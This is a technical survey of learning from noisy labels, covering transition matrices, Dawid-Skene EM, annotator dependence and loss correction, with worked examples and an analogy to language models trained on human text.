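# Learning true labels from fallible annotators, and what it implies for inferring truth from human text

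## True labels, reported labels and the two probabilities a classifier can learn

Label-noise learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train a classifier when some training labels are wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as X-rays into healthy or diseased, or claims into true or false. It learns its rule from examples that each pair a case's features (whatever the program can observe, such as the pixels of the X-ray) with a label. The labels mostly come from people, who make mistakes. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) lists some common sources of error in medicine: physicians who disagree about the same image, cheap crowd workers, and software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports.

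A classifier trained on labels from fallible annotators can learn to predict either the true label of a case or the label people would give it. These are the same in most cases, so the difference is easy to overlook. The central question of the field is when training produces a classifier that predicts the true label.

The clean label, Y, is the true class of a case, which is hidden from the learner. The noisy label, Ỹ, is the class that an annotator (anyone who supplies labels) reports. Given the features x, the clean posterior η(x) is the probability of each true class, and the noisy posterior η̃(x) is the probability of each reported class. With two classes, each posterior can be written as a single number. If the classes are true and false, η(x) is the probability that a claim is true, and η̃(x) is the probability that an annotator calls it true.

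The clean posterior can be between zero and one. Two patients can have indistinguishable X-rays when only one has the disease, so some uncertainty would remain in the data even if the annotator never made a mistake. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) allows for this and uses "noise" only for the extra uncertainty from labelling.

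### From the true label to the reported one

A transition matrix T connects the two posteriors. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an annotator reports class j when the true class is i, so each row adds up to one. For perfect annotators, T has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

One such table is enough for a whole problem only if the errors depend on the true class and on nothing else about the case. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) defines this condition, called class-dependent noise, as the reported label being independent of the features given the true class. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that people mislabel a blurred X-ray of a diseased lung no more often than a sharp one.

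Under instance-dependent noise, the error rates also vary with the particular case, so T becomes a function T(x). Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, motivates this by noting that cases near the boundary between two classes look alike, so experts get them wrong more often. This model is more realistic, but *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding* (2021) points out that with K classes, an unrestricted T(x) needs a K-by-K table for every case.

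The equation that links the posteriors takes two steps. A report of class j can come about through any true class i, so for a fixed case one adds up the routes:

P(Ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ P(Y = i | x) · P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, x)

If the noise is class-dependent, the last factor is just T_ij, whatever the case. The sum is then Σᵢ ηᵢ(x) T_ij, and written for all classes at once it becomes

η̃(x) = Tᵀη(x)

where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns exchanged. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give the same relation for instance-dependent noise, with T(x) in place of T.

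Now suppose that people call a true claim true 90% of the time and a false claim true 30% of the time. The first row of T is (0.9, 0.1), the second is (0.3, 0.7), and the equation shrinks to

η̃(x) = 0.9 η(x) + 0.3 (1 − η(x)) = 0.3 + 0.6 η(x)

| Chance the claim is true | Chance people call it true | Better guess about the claim | Guess from a cut at one half on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | false | false |
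| 0.2 | 0.42 | false | false |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | false | true |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | true | true |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | true | true |
| 1 | 0.90 | true | true |

A claim in the 0.4 row is more likely false than true, yet more than half of people would endorse it, so a classifier that accepts every claim with a noisy probability above one half wrongly accepts it. Setting 0.3 + 0.6η equal to 0.5 gives η = 1/3, so the effective threshold on the clean probability is one third, and the classifier wrongly accepts every claim between one third and one half. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, derives the general formula for this threshold, which is one half minus the false acceptance rate, all divided by one minus the sum of the two error rates. Here that is 0.2 divided by 0.6.

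The divisor, one minus the sum of the two error rates, measures how much information about the facts survives in the reports. Here it is 0.6, because people wrongly reject 10% of true claims and wrongly accept 30% of false ones. If the error rates added up to one, the divisor would be zero and people would call true and false claims true equally often, so the reports would carry no information about the facts. The theory therefore usually requires a sum below one, which still allows one of the rates to exceed one half, as Diochnos notes.

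### What training converges to

A classifier that outputs probabilities learns by adjusting itself to make a loss small, the loss being a number that scores each prediction against the label. The most common choice is cross-entropy. If the classifier gives probability p to the label "true", it incurs a loss of −log p when the label turns out to be "true" and −log(1 − p) when it does not. Suppose annotators label a certain type of claim "true" a fraction q of the time. The average loss on those claims is

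−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. The best policy under this loss is to report the actual frequency of the label. Losses with that property are proper losses, and squared error is another. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) adds the word "strictly" when no other prediction does equally well.

In ordinary training the labels are noisy, so q is η̃(x). For the claim with clean probability 0.4, the loss is smallest at 0.54. The loss is calculated from the reported labels, without checking whether the claim is true. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the noisy posterior, training on a strictly proper loss converges to that posterior, so the model accurately predicts how likely annotators are to label a claim true.

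Real models have limits and can fail to learn even the noisy posterior. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a simple example using logistic regression, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to the probabilities. The features of the two classes are spread evenly over two overlapping stretches of a line, so the correct probability is one half throughout the overlap and jumps at its ends. An S-shaped curve cannot take that form, and the best-fitting one gives misleading probabilities. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) finds that, in general, too small a class of models yields the best available approximation to the probabilities, where the loss determines which approximation is best. The model is still approximating the noisy posterior. If it is too simple to reproduce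 people's odder mistakes, it might happen to be closer to the truth, but the loss does not push it in that direction.

More data of the same sort does not help either. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study calibration, the property that among cases given a probability of 80%, about 80% turn out positive. They show that scoring a model against an annotator's labels compares it with a straight-line distortion of the truth, which is 0.3 + 0.6η in the example, and that a larger sample only estimates the distorted line more precisely. A majority vote may not remove the distortion. If three people with the 90% and 30% rates err independently, their majority accepts a true claim 97.2% of the time and a false one 21.6% of the time. This narrows the range of clean probabilities that lead to a wrong answer, but a claim with clean probability 0.4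 still gets a majority of "true" about 52% of the time.

To measure this damage, Hanada and Futami took classifiers trained on four tabular datasets, simulated between two and four fallible annotators, and adjusted the classifiers' probabilities to match the average annotation. They tried three adjustment methods on each dataset, and in eleven of the twelve combinations the adjusted probabilities fitted the original labels worse than the unadjusted ones had. On income data, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency rose from 6.6 percentage points to between 9 and 12, depending on the method. They also ran a test using real people's mistakes in labelling photographs as animals or vehicles. Adjusting to the annotators cut the measured error against their labels from 2.8 points to under half a point, which would have looked like a clear success to anyone who had only those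 labels, but the error against the reference labels grew.

Such a person measures what Diochnos calls a disagreement rate, which is error against labels that may be faulty, rather than risk, which is error against clean labels. For the claim with a 0.4 probability of being true, answering "true" disagrees with people 46% of the time and is wrong 60% of the time, while answering "false" disagrees with people 54% of the time and is wrong 40% of the time. Answering "true" would therefore score better on a test set labelled by the same people, even though it is wrong more often.

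### Three goals that are easy to confuse

How much this matters depends on whether we want the classifier to give the right class, the right probability, or the right account of who errs and how. Papers on label noise address all three goals, and people often mistake success at one for success at another.

Getting the right class is the least demanding goal, since it requires only that the class people report most often be the one most likely to be true. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three classes whose clean probabilities are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. If the reported probabilities are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, the first and third are badly off, but the second class is still the most likely. For two classes, Menon and colleagues prove that if people are equally likely to err in either direction on a given case, and err less than half the time, then a threshold of one half selects exactly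 the same cases whether it is applied to the noisy or the clean probabilities. This holds even if some cases are much harder than others. The 90% and 30% rates violate the equal-error condition, because people there accept falsehoods more often than they reject truths.

Ranking is more robust than classification in this example. Because 0.3 + 0.6η increases with η, sorting claims by how often people endorse them also sorts them by how likely they are to be true. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, a 2015 paper, shows that one can optimise a standard measure of ranking quality without knowing the error rates. However, the reports alone are not enough to determine where in the ranking to put the cutoff between true and false.

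The right probability is harder to get, and many decisions depend on it. Suppose someone will act on a claim only if it is at least 90% likely to be true, and that people mislabel 20% of true claims and 20% of false ones. By the result of Menon and colleagues, the matching threshold for the probability that people label the claim true is 0.74. If people err only 5% of the time, it is 0.86. Symmetric errors leave a threshold of one half unchanged, but every other threshold shifts with the error rate, so it has to vary from case to case if the error rate does.

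Penso shows that a classifier's probabilities can be badly wrong even when its choice of class is unaffected. In one of his experiments, a network classified chest X-rays correctly about 66% of the time, and he used a standard one-parameter adjustment to match its confidence to its accuracy. The adjustment cut the calibration error from 4.6% to 1.6% when he used clean labels, but raised it to 11.8% when he deliberately corrupted a fifth of them, although it never changes which class the network ranks first. An error of about this size is expected, because a network that is right 66% of the time agrees with the corrupted set of labels only about 53% of the time, and the adjustment lowers its confidence to match.

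Correcting for annotators' errors requires knowing T, or a separate T for each annotator. Anyone who knows T can recover the right probability by inverting the matrix. For the claim that people endorse 54% of the time, this gives (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.4. But the reports do not determine T. Suppose someone believes that people never make mistakes and that the true chance of each claim is 0.3 + 0.6η(x). For every claim, this person makes the same predictions about what people will say as someone who knows the real error rates, so no number of further reports from single annotators could show which of them is right. In statistical terms, T is not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed data does not fix it uniquely. *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes the point generally by splitting a transition matrix into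 a product of two and counting one of the factors as part of the clean posterior. Identifying T requires further assumptions, for example that some claims are certainly true or that several annotators err independently. Much of the field's history is a search for plausible assumptions that are sufficient to identify T.

A statement in human writing resembles a noisy label. The fact corresponds to the hidden true class, the writer to the annotator, and the claim with its context to the features. Language models learn mainly by minimising cross-entropy on what people wrote, so the argument about proper losses suggests that they are trained to predict what people would say, and that truth affects this target only by shaping what people say. Some proposals for probabilistic world models build in the distinction between what is said and what is true by treating a statement as a record that someone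 said something. Yet writers differ from hired annotators in ways that could matter. They choose which claims to discuss, they copy one another, and some of them intend to mislead. The following sections lead to the question of whether the parallel holds well enough for the methods of label-noise learning to carry over, and under which conditions.

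## Inferring the truth from annotators who disagree, 1979 to 2010

A single set of labels does not show how often the annotator was wrong. If several people label the same cases and each case has one right answer, every disagreement means that someone made a mistake. One can estimate how often each person errs from the pattern of disagreements, without seeing a true label. But the estimates depend on assumptions about the annotators that the labels often cannot confirm.

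### One error table for each annotator

The classic method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which started from the problem of compiling a patient record when the clinicians' entries contain errors and nobody has the true answers. They treated the true answer as an unobserved variable and estimated it together with each observer's error rates. Treating the most senior clinician as infallible instead would bias all the error rates, because every disagreement with that person would count as somebody else's mistake. Taking the majority answer would give a careless observer the same vote as a careful one.

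Their model has a separate transition matrix for each annotator. Let T_r(c, k) be the probability that annotator r reports class k when the true class is c, and let π_c be the share of cases whose true class is c. Errors depend only on the true class, as in the class-dependent noise of the previous section. The annotators are also conditionally independent: among cases of the same true class, one annotator's mistake is no guide to whether another will make one. The probability that R annotators give the reports k₁ to k_R on a case is then

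P(k₁, …, k_R) = Σ_c π_c · T₁(c, k₁) · … · T_R(c, k_R)

Anyone who knew the true classes could fill in the tables by counting. Anyone who knew the tables could work out the probability of each true class by Bayes' rule. The expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM, starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. In the expectation step it computes, for each case i, the probability q_i(c) that the true class is c:

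q_i(c) = π_c ∏_r T_r(c, k_ir) / Σ_d π_d ∏_r T_r(d, k_ir)

Here k_ir is the report of annotator r on case i, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. In the maximisation step the algorithm recounts the tables and class shares, using these probabilities as fractional cases:

T_r(c, k) = (sum of q_i(c) over the cases that r labelled k) / (sum of q_i(c) over all cases)

π_c = (1/N) Σ_i q_i(c)

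where N is the number of cases. For example, an annotator has labelled five claims, and the current probabilities that they are true are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The annotator accepted the first three. The five claims amount to 2.7 true ones, of which the annotator accepted 2.0, so the new estimate of how often this person accepts a true claim is 2.0/2.7, or 74%.

The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", commonly starts from the fraction of annotators who chose each class. Each round makes the observed reports at least as probable as before, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. They can settle on a local optimum, so people often run the algorithm from several starting points.

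The result is a weighted vote. Suppose annotators A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whether a claim is true or false, and half of all claims are true. If A rejects a claim that B and C accept, the probability of these reports is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if the claim is true and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if it is false. The claim is therefore true with probability 51%. A majority vote also accepts the claim, but does not show how close the decision was.

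### Learning the classifier at the same time

Dawid and Skene's method labels only cases that people have already looked at. To handle new cases as well, *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) trains a classifier while estimating the true labels, instead of following the more obvious procedure of estimating the labels first and training on them afterwards. It replaces the fixed class share π in the expectation step with the classifier's probability for each case, and retrains the classifier in every maximisation step, using the q_i as labels.

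This lets the features influence the estimate of the truth. If the classifier gives the disputed claim a 40% chance of being true before anyone votes, the probability after the votes is 41% instead of 51%, and the verdict changes. It also changes what the classifier learns, because cross-entropy pulls a classifier towards the average label for each kind of case, as the previous section showed. If the error tables are right, the average of q_i over cases with the same features is the clean posterior η(x), so the same loss as in ordinary training now pulls the classifier towards the right target.

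Raykar and colleagues tested the method on 2,115 suspicious regions on mammograms, each of which a biopsy had shown to be cancerous or harmless. They simulated labels from two expert radiologists and three novices, and scored each classifier by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random cancer above a random harmless region. A classifier trained on the biopsy results scored 0.915, and one trained on majority votes scored 0.882. The joint method scored 0.913, almost as high as training on the biopsy results. Estimating the labels first and then training a classifier on them gave only 0.884.

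The simulated radiologists obeyed the model exactly, so that experiment could not show what happens when the assumptions fail. A smaller test used 75 breast lesions that four real radiologists had assessed. The joint method scored 0.879, against 0.828 for majority voting and 0.909 for the biopsies. Real radiologists depart from the model. Raykar and colleagues concede in footnotes that some are better at particular kinds of lesion, and that almost all agree on an advanced cancer because it is easy to see. The method still helped, although 75 lesions are too few to say by how much.

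### Why three annotators can be enough

To estimate annotators' error rates without an answer key, an algorithm needs at least as many independent numbers from the data as there are unknowns. With two classes, each annotator has two error rates, and the share of true claims is one more unknown, so two annotators make five unknowns. Two annotators can give four combinations of answers, whose frequencies add up to one. The data therefore provide only three independent numbers, and infinitely many sets of error rates fit equally well. Three annotators can give eight combinations, which provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

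Equal counts do not guarantee a unique solution, but this case has one, which can be found by hand. The calculation is simplest when half the claims are true and each annotator errs equally often in both directions. Fu, Chen and colleagues use it in *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) for weak supervision, which means labelling data with many cheap, unreliable sources such as keyword rules. In both the answers and the truth Y, +1 means "true" and −1 means "false". An annotator's answer times Y is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product is the annotator's margin, the rate of right answers minus the rate of wrong ones. A, B and C have margins of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

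Nobody can observe the margins directly. But multiplying A's answer by B's gives the same number as multiplying (A's answer × Y) by (B's answer × Y), because Y² is always 1. If A and B err independently, the average of this product is the product of their margins. So the observable averages are

A and B: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

A and C: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

B and C: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

In terms of agreement, A and B give the same answer 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. Multiplying the two averages that involve A and dividing by the third cancels the other margins:

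0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 = 0.8²

The square root is A's margin of 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same method gives the other two annotators' accuracies. Intuitively, A agrees with both colleagues more often than they agree with each other, and if the annotators' errors are independent, this can only be because A is right more often.

The division makes the estimate unreliable when the other two annotators are poor. With 100 claims, the average product for B and C has a standard error of about 0.1. If the average were one standard error too high, A's estimated accuracy would fall to 84%, and if it were one standard error too low, the estimate would rise above 100%. With 10,000 claims, being off by one standard error in either direction would give 89% or 91%. Fu and colleagues compute the estimate from every available trio and take the mean or median.

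If people err more in one direction, the plain products are slightly off. Two annotators who accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones have margins of 0.6, which should multiply to 0.36, but their average product is 0.40 because some of their agreement comes from a shared lean towards "true". With equal numbers of true and false claims, subtracting the product of their average answers, 0.2 × 0.2, gives 0.36. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves that a version of the three-way calculation recovers unequal error rates if the share of each class is known. If it isn't, it can be calculated using the seventh number, which describes how all three answers vary together.

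Yu, Ding and Bach (2022) show in *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* that with more classes, independent sources still determine the error rates under mild conditions, even if a source only narrows a case down to several classes. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) find in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that with two classes, three labels per case can be enough to determine the error rates even when those rates differ from case to case.

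### Reversed annotators and copied answers

0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8. If all three margins change sign, the product of any two stays the same, so the data fit equally well if A, B and C are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time and every label means its opposite. Researchers cannot rule out either solution by collecting more data, so they choose one by assumption. *Embroid* (2023) assumes that each source is better than random, while Fu and colleagues assume only that the sources are better than random on average.

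The assumption is that people do better than chance over the whole set of cases, so everyone can still be wrong about a particular claim. This is usually safe for hired annotators but less safe for a collection of popular misconceptions, where most people could be wrong most of the time. The method would then report the misconceptions as facts and rate the few people who knew better as less reliable.

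Copying is more troublesome because it leaves the better-than-chance assumption intact. Let B stop judging claims and repeat A's answers. Now A and B always agree, so their average product is 1. B agrees with C exactly as often as A does, so the other two products are both 0.32. The formula for A gives

1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1

and the formula for B gives the same. Both appear infallible, although each is wrong about one claim in ten. C's accuracy comes out at 66%, which is just the rate at which C agrees with A. Copying half the time is enough to distort the results:

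| Annotator | Estimate if all judge independently | If B copies A half the time: actual, estimated | If B always copies A: actual, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90%, 96% | 90%, 100% |
| B | 80% | 85%, 90% | 90%, 100% |
| C | 70% | 70%, 67% | 70%, 66% |

These data show no sign of a problem, because the answers would be exactly the same if A and B were infallible and C were right 66% of the time. The model's unobserved variable is meant to represent the truth, but fitting the model only makes it represent whatever best explains why the annotators agree, which here is A's opinion. Copied claims in training text create the same problem.

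### Dependent tests and dependent judges

People can make the same errors without copying each other, for example because they had the same training or find the same cases hard. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) find that Dawid and Skene's model does not reproduce the patterns in real rating data. To account for hard cases, they add properties of each case, including its difficulty, to the model.

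Medical statisticians have studied dependence for longer, because diagnostic tests pose the same problem as annotators, with the patient's disease as the hidden label. Not all of them consider independence a bad assumption. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compares ways of reading a gene variant, finds no convincing evidence of correlated errors between its methods. It also notes that checking for such errors requires more than three tests. With three, fitting the model uses all seven observable numbers and leaves none to check it against.

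With a fourth test, the data provide six more numbers than the model needs, but these are of limited use for checking whether the tests' errors are independent. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests in 504 settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. In every setting, tests 1 and 2 made correlated errors on diseased patients, while tests 3 and 4 were independent. They then fitted a model that assumed all four tests were independent and checked which pairs agreed more than the model predicted. The most common check flagged the correlated pair in 12% of datasets and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 65%. The model also typically overstated the sensitivity of the correlated tests (the share of diseased patients they catch) by 9 percentage points, and by close to 40 in the worst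 settings.

The copying example suggests why the wrong pair appears dependent. Once the model treats A and B as infallible, it underestimates the other annotators' accuracy and so predicts too little agreement between them. If a fourth annotator, D, were as accurate as B was originally, C and D would have an average product of 0.24. The model would predict about 0.15, and the excess would appear as dependence between C and D.

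Knowing the dependence in advance helps a lot. Fu and colleagues ask the user which sources are related and avoid putting those in the same trio, so if A and B are related, A could go with C and D instead. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that used the disease patterns of real studies, and found that adding the correct links between tests improved the estimates substantially. When the model had to find the links from the data, it did reasonably well if the dependence affected only diseased or only healthy patients, but often failed to converge on an answer when the pattern was more complex. It is also hard to choose between rival patterns from the data. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, notes that different models of dependence can give substantially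 different estimates of accuracy, and that ten or fewer tests are rarely enough to tell the models apart.

Since 2025 much of this research has turned to language models that act as judges, for example by choosing the better of two answers. Such judges often have overlapping training data, so independence is doubtful from the start. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the dependence against trusted labels. Their main panel consisted of five small open models with two prompts each, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of judges, where n is the actual number and ρ the average correlation:

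n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

More accurate judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula, the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

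A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. The majority of those three judges was right 93.3% of the time, while a mixed panel of eleven, with an effective number of 3.8, was right 91.5% of the time. Shared errors matter most when someone uses agreement as a measure of confidence, because a unanimous verdict from such judges is weaker evidence than it appears. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a case where the vote of all nine judges was less accurate than the best single judge, and established methods of combining the votes did not make up for the correlation.

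Modelling the dependence can recover some of the loss. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, extend Dawid and Skene's approach with a term for each pair of judges, which makes their agreement more or less likely than independence would imply. They used six language models as judges and no true labels in training. Compared with a weighted vote that assumes independence, their method raised accuracy from 82% to 90% at deciding whether a passage answers a question, from 72% to 79% at spotting toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% at spotting faulty summaries.

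They also prove that adding judges may not help. In their construction every judge is better than chance. On negative cases the judges lean slightly towards "no". On most positive cases they all lean strongly towards "yes", but on a fixed fraction of them they all lean strongly towards "no". A rule that assumes independence treats the strong "no" as overwhelming evidence for a negative, and adding judges does not correct this mistake. Someone who knew that only positive cases produce such lopsided votes would get nearly every case right. Although the construction is artificial, in general the size of a majority means little unless one knows why people agree.

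### Finding the copiers

Truth discovery applies these ideas to sources, such as websites, that contradict each other about a fact like a book's author or a flight's arrival time. The methods alternate between estimating how reliable each source is and estimating which value is correct, much as EM does. Websites often copy from one another, so copying has received more attention in truth discovery than in work on hired annotators.

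The usual sign that one site copies another is a shared mistake. Suppose two sites are each right 80% of the time, and an erring site is equally likely to give any of ten wrong values. If the sites are independent, they will both be right on 64% of facts and share the same wrong value on 0.4% (ten values, each with probability 0.02 × 0.02). If one site copies everything from the other, those figures rise to 80% and 20%. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying versus independence by 1.25, and a shared wrong answer multiplies them by 50, so one shared error is about as strong a sign of copying as 17 or 18 shared right answers.

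Shared errors are much weaker evidence of copying when labels are true or false, because there is only one way to be wrong. Independent sites then share an error on 4% of facts, and the factor of 50 drops to 5. The factor also drops if most sources that err make the same popular mistake, so a shared misconception can look like copying. Confusing the two may not matter when weighing evidence, since in both cases the second source adds less than it seems to. Even a long list of shared errors does not establish who copied whom, or whether both sites copied the errors from a third.

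The more basic problem is that detecting copying requires knowing which answers are wrong. In the example with A, B and C, the estimated truth is A's opinion, so A and B appear to share no mistakes and the test for copying finds nothing. The method needs either enough independent sources to outweigh the copies or some separately checked facts. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the errors the judges share. They also used such examples to choose between a plain majority vote and rules that allow for shared errors. The procedure chose the plain majority on all eight sets of factual claims they tested, so discounting dependent judges is not always worthwhile.

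### When there may be no true label

All of these methods assume that each case has exactly one true class. Critics object that annotators often disagree without anyone making a mistake. A sentence can be ambiguous, or people can apply different standards to a word such as "toxic", and in those cases there is no single true label. An annotator who often dissents from the majority may be applying different criteria correctly.

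Dawid and Skene's model would give that observer a lower accuracy. Suppose 60% of annotators judge comments by one standard of toxicity and 40% by another, the standards conflict on 30% of comments, equally often in each direction, and everyone applies their own standard without error. Given enough annotators and comments, the best-fitting model takes the larger group's standard as the truth and gives everyone in the smaller group an accuracy of 70%. That figure reflects how often the two standards conflict, but it looks like a measure of competence. Members of the smaller group also agree with each other more often than the model predicts, as they would if they were copying, so someone testing for dependence could mistake a difference in values for copying.

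Allowing the clean posterior to lie between zero and one does not answer the objection, because each case would still have a definite answer, which is what the critics deny.

A better reply is that many questions have an answer regardless of what people think. Radiologists disagree about lesions, but a lesion either is or isn't cancerous, and a biopsy can usually show which. Raykar and colleagues admit that sometimes even a biopsy cannot, which leaves only what they call "subjective ground truth". When a question has an answer, disagreement shows that the case is hard, and it makes sense to estimate annotators' error rates.

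Where no such check exists, researchers can redefine the target. Han and colleagues say that their model infers "consensus categories", a more modest aim than truth. In the toxicity experiment of Balasubramanian and colleagues, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its human annotators said so. This makes the question answerable, but the 79% accuracy there measures agreement with a human majority. If the majority is prejudiced against some dialect, a method that scored perfectly would reproduce the prejudice.

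Others predict the distribution of people's answers instead of a single label. Ordinary training on individual labels optimizes for this distribution directly, whereas for a question about cancer the distribution is only a distorted version of the target. The labels still have to come from people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested whether a panel of language models could replace human annotators, and found that the models' correlated errors severely limited how well the panel captured human disagreement.

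The objection is therefore strongest for questions of taste, policy and loosely defined words, and weak for factual questions such as whether a tumour is malignant or a flight arrived on time. Specifying whose standard applies can often turn the first kind of question into a factual one. For example, "Is this comment toxic?" may have no answer, but "Does this comment break the forum's written rule against slurs?" usually has one, and annotators can get it wrong.

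## Correcting for known error rates, and estimating them from certain cases, 1988 to 2017

Most training sets have only one label per case, so they contain no disagreements from which to estimate how often annotators err. A learner can still correct for errors in single labels if the error rates are known. If they aren't, estimating them requires an assumption about the cases themselves, usually that the true labels of some cases are certain.

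In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied the simplest kind of error, random classification noise, in which every label has the same probability r of being wrong, regardless of the case or its true class. Their example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller, but occasionally misses contraband or incriminates an innocent person whose luggage someone else has used. The official has a finite list of candidate rules for identifying smugglers, one of which is always correct.

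If searches never failed, the official could discard every rule that contradicts a search. With errors, a single bad search can eliminate the perfect rule. Angluin and Laird instead pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest searches. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with a search when the rule is wrong and the search right, or the reverse, so its expected rate of disagreement is

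d(1 − r) + (1 − d)r = r + d(1 − 2r)

If r is below one half, this is smallest at d = 0. Given enough searches, the perfect rule therefore has the lowest rate of disagreement. That rate is r, so the official learns the error rate as well. The official needs more data than if there were no errors, because errors multiply the gap between the perfect rule and other rules by 1 − 2r, and the number of examples in Angluin and Laird's bound grows with the inverse square of that gap. If the official can only assume that r is at most 40%, the bound is about 20 times as large as it would be if r could be assumed to be at most 5%.

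The result depends on errors being unrelated to the case, as Angluin and Laird show with a counterexample. Suppose there are two types of traveller, and all of them are smugglers. Searches fail 60% of the time on the first type, which makes up a tenth of travellers, and 48% of the time on the second. The correct rule, "everyone smuggles", disagrees with 49.2% of searches. A rule that clears the first type disagrees with only 47.2%, so choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements gives the wrong answer, even though most searches are right.

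The existence of a perfect rule also matters. If every claim were plainly true or plainly false from its features, even the unequal errors of the running example (people accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones) would do no harm, because most reports on each claim would still be correct. Unequal errors cause trouble when cases are uncertain, as with the claim that is 40% likely to be true but that 54% of people accept.

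### Two corrections for known error rates

Natarajan and colleagues allow both complications. Their idea is to change the loss so that noisy labels produce, on average, the loss that clean labels would have produced. For some prediction, let ℓ_true be the ordinary loss if the claim is true and ℓ_false the loss if it is false. We want two new losses, a for when people report "true" and b for when they report "false", that average out correctly for true claims and for false ones:

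0.9a + 0.1b = ℓ_true

0.3a + 0.7b = ℓ_false

Solving the equations gives

a = 1.17 ℓ_true − 0.17 ℓ_false

b = −0.5 ℓ_true + 1.5 ℓ_false

In 2017 Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this to any number of classes and applied it to deep networks. The left-hand sides of the two equations are the rows of T multiplied by the new losses, so the solution is to multiply the vector of ordinary losses ℓ by the inverse of T. Patrini and colleagues call this backward correction. The proof that it targets clean labels takes one line. For a case with clean posterior η, the average corrected loss over the reports is

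η̃ᵀT⁻¹ℓ = (Tᵀη)ᵀT⁻¹ℓ = ηᵀTT⁻¹ℓ = ηᵀℓ

which is the average ordinary loss over the clean labels. For the claim with clean probability 0.4, the weight on ℓ_true is 0.54 × 1.17 − 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the weight on ℓ_false is 0.6. Cross-entropy with those weights is smallest at a prediction of 0.4.

Forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction. The network outputs p, its estimate of the clean posterior. Before computing the loss, one converts p into the corresponding prediction about reports, Tᵀp, and compares that with the reported label. In the example the converted prediction is 0.3 + 0.6p, and the average cross-entropy for the same claim is

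−0.54 log(0.3 + 0.6p) − 0.46 log(0.7 − 0.6p)

A strictly proper loss is smallest when the predicted frequency of reports equals the true frequency. That requires 0.3 + 0.6p = 0.54, so p = 0.4. With more classes, the same argument gives Tᵀp = η̃ = Tᵀη. If T has an inverse, the only solution is p = η.

Both corrections recover the clean posterior if the errors depend only on the true class, T is known and invertible, the loss is strictly proper, the data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough. They differ when some of these conditions fail. Backward correction reproduces the clean loss for every prediction, so it works with any loss, including losses designed only to get the class right, and a network too simple to represent η still learns the function with the lowest clean loss among those it can represent. Forward correction guarantees only that the minimum is in the same place.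 Such a network trained with it learns the function that best fits the reports, which may be a different one.

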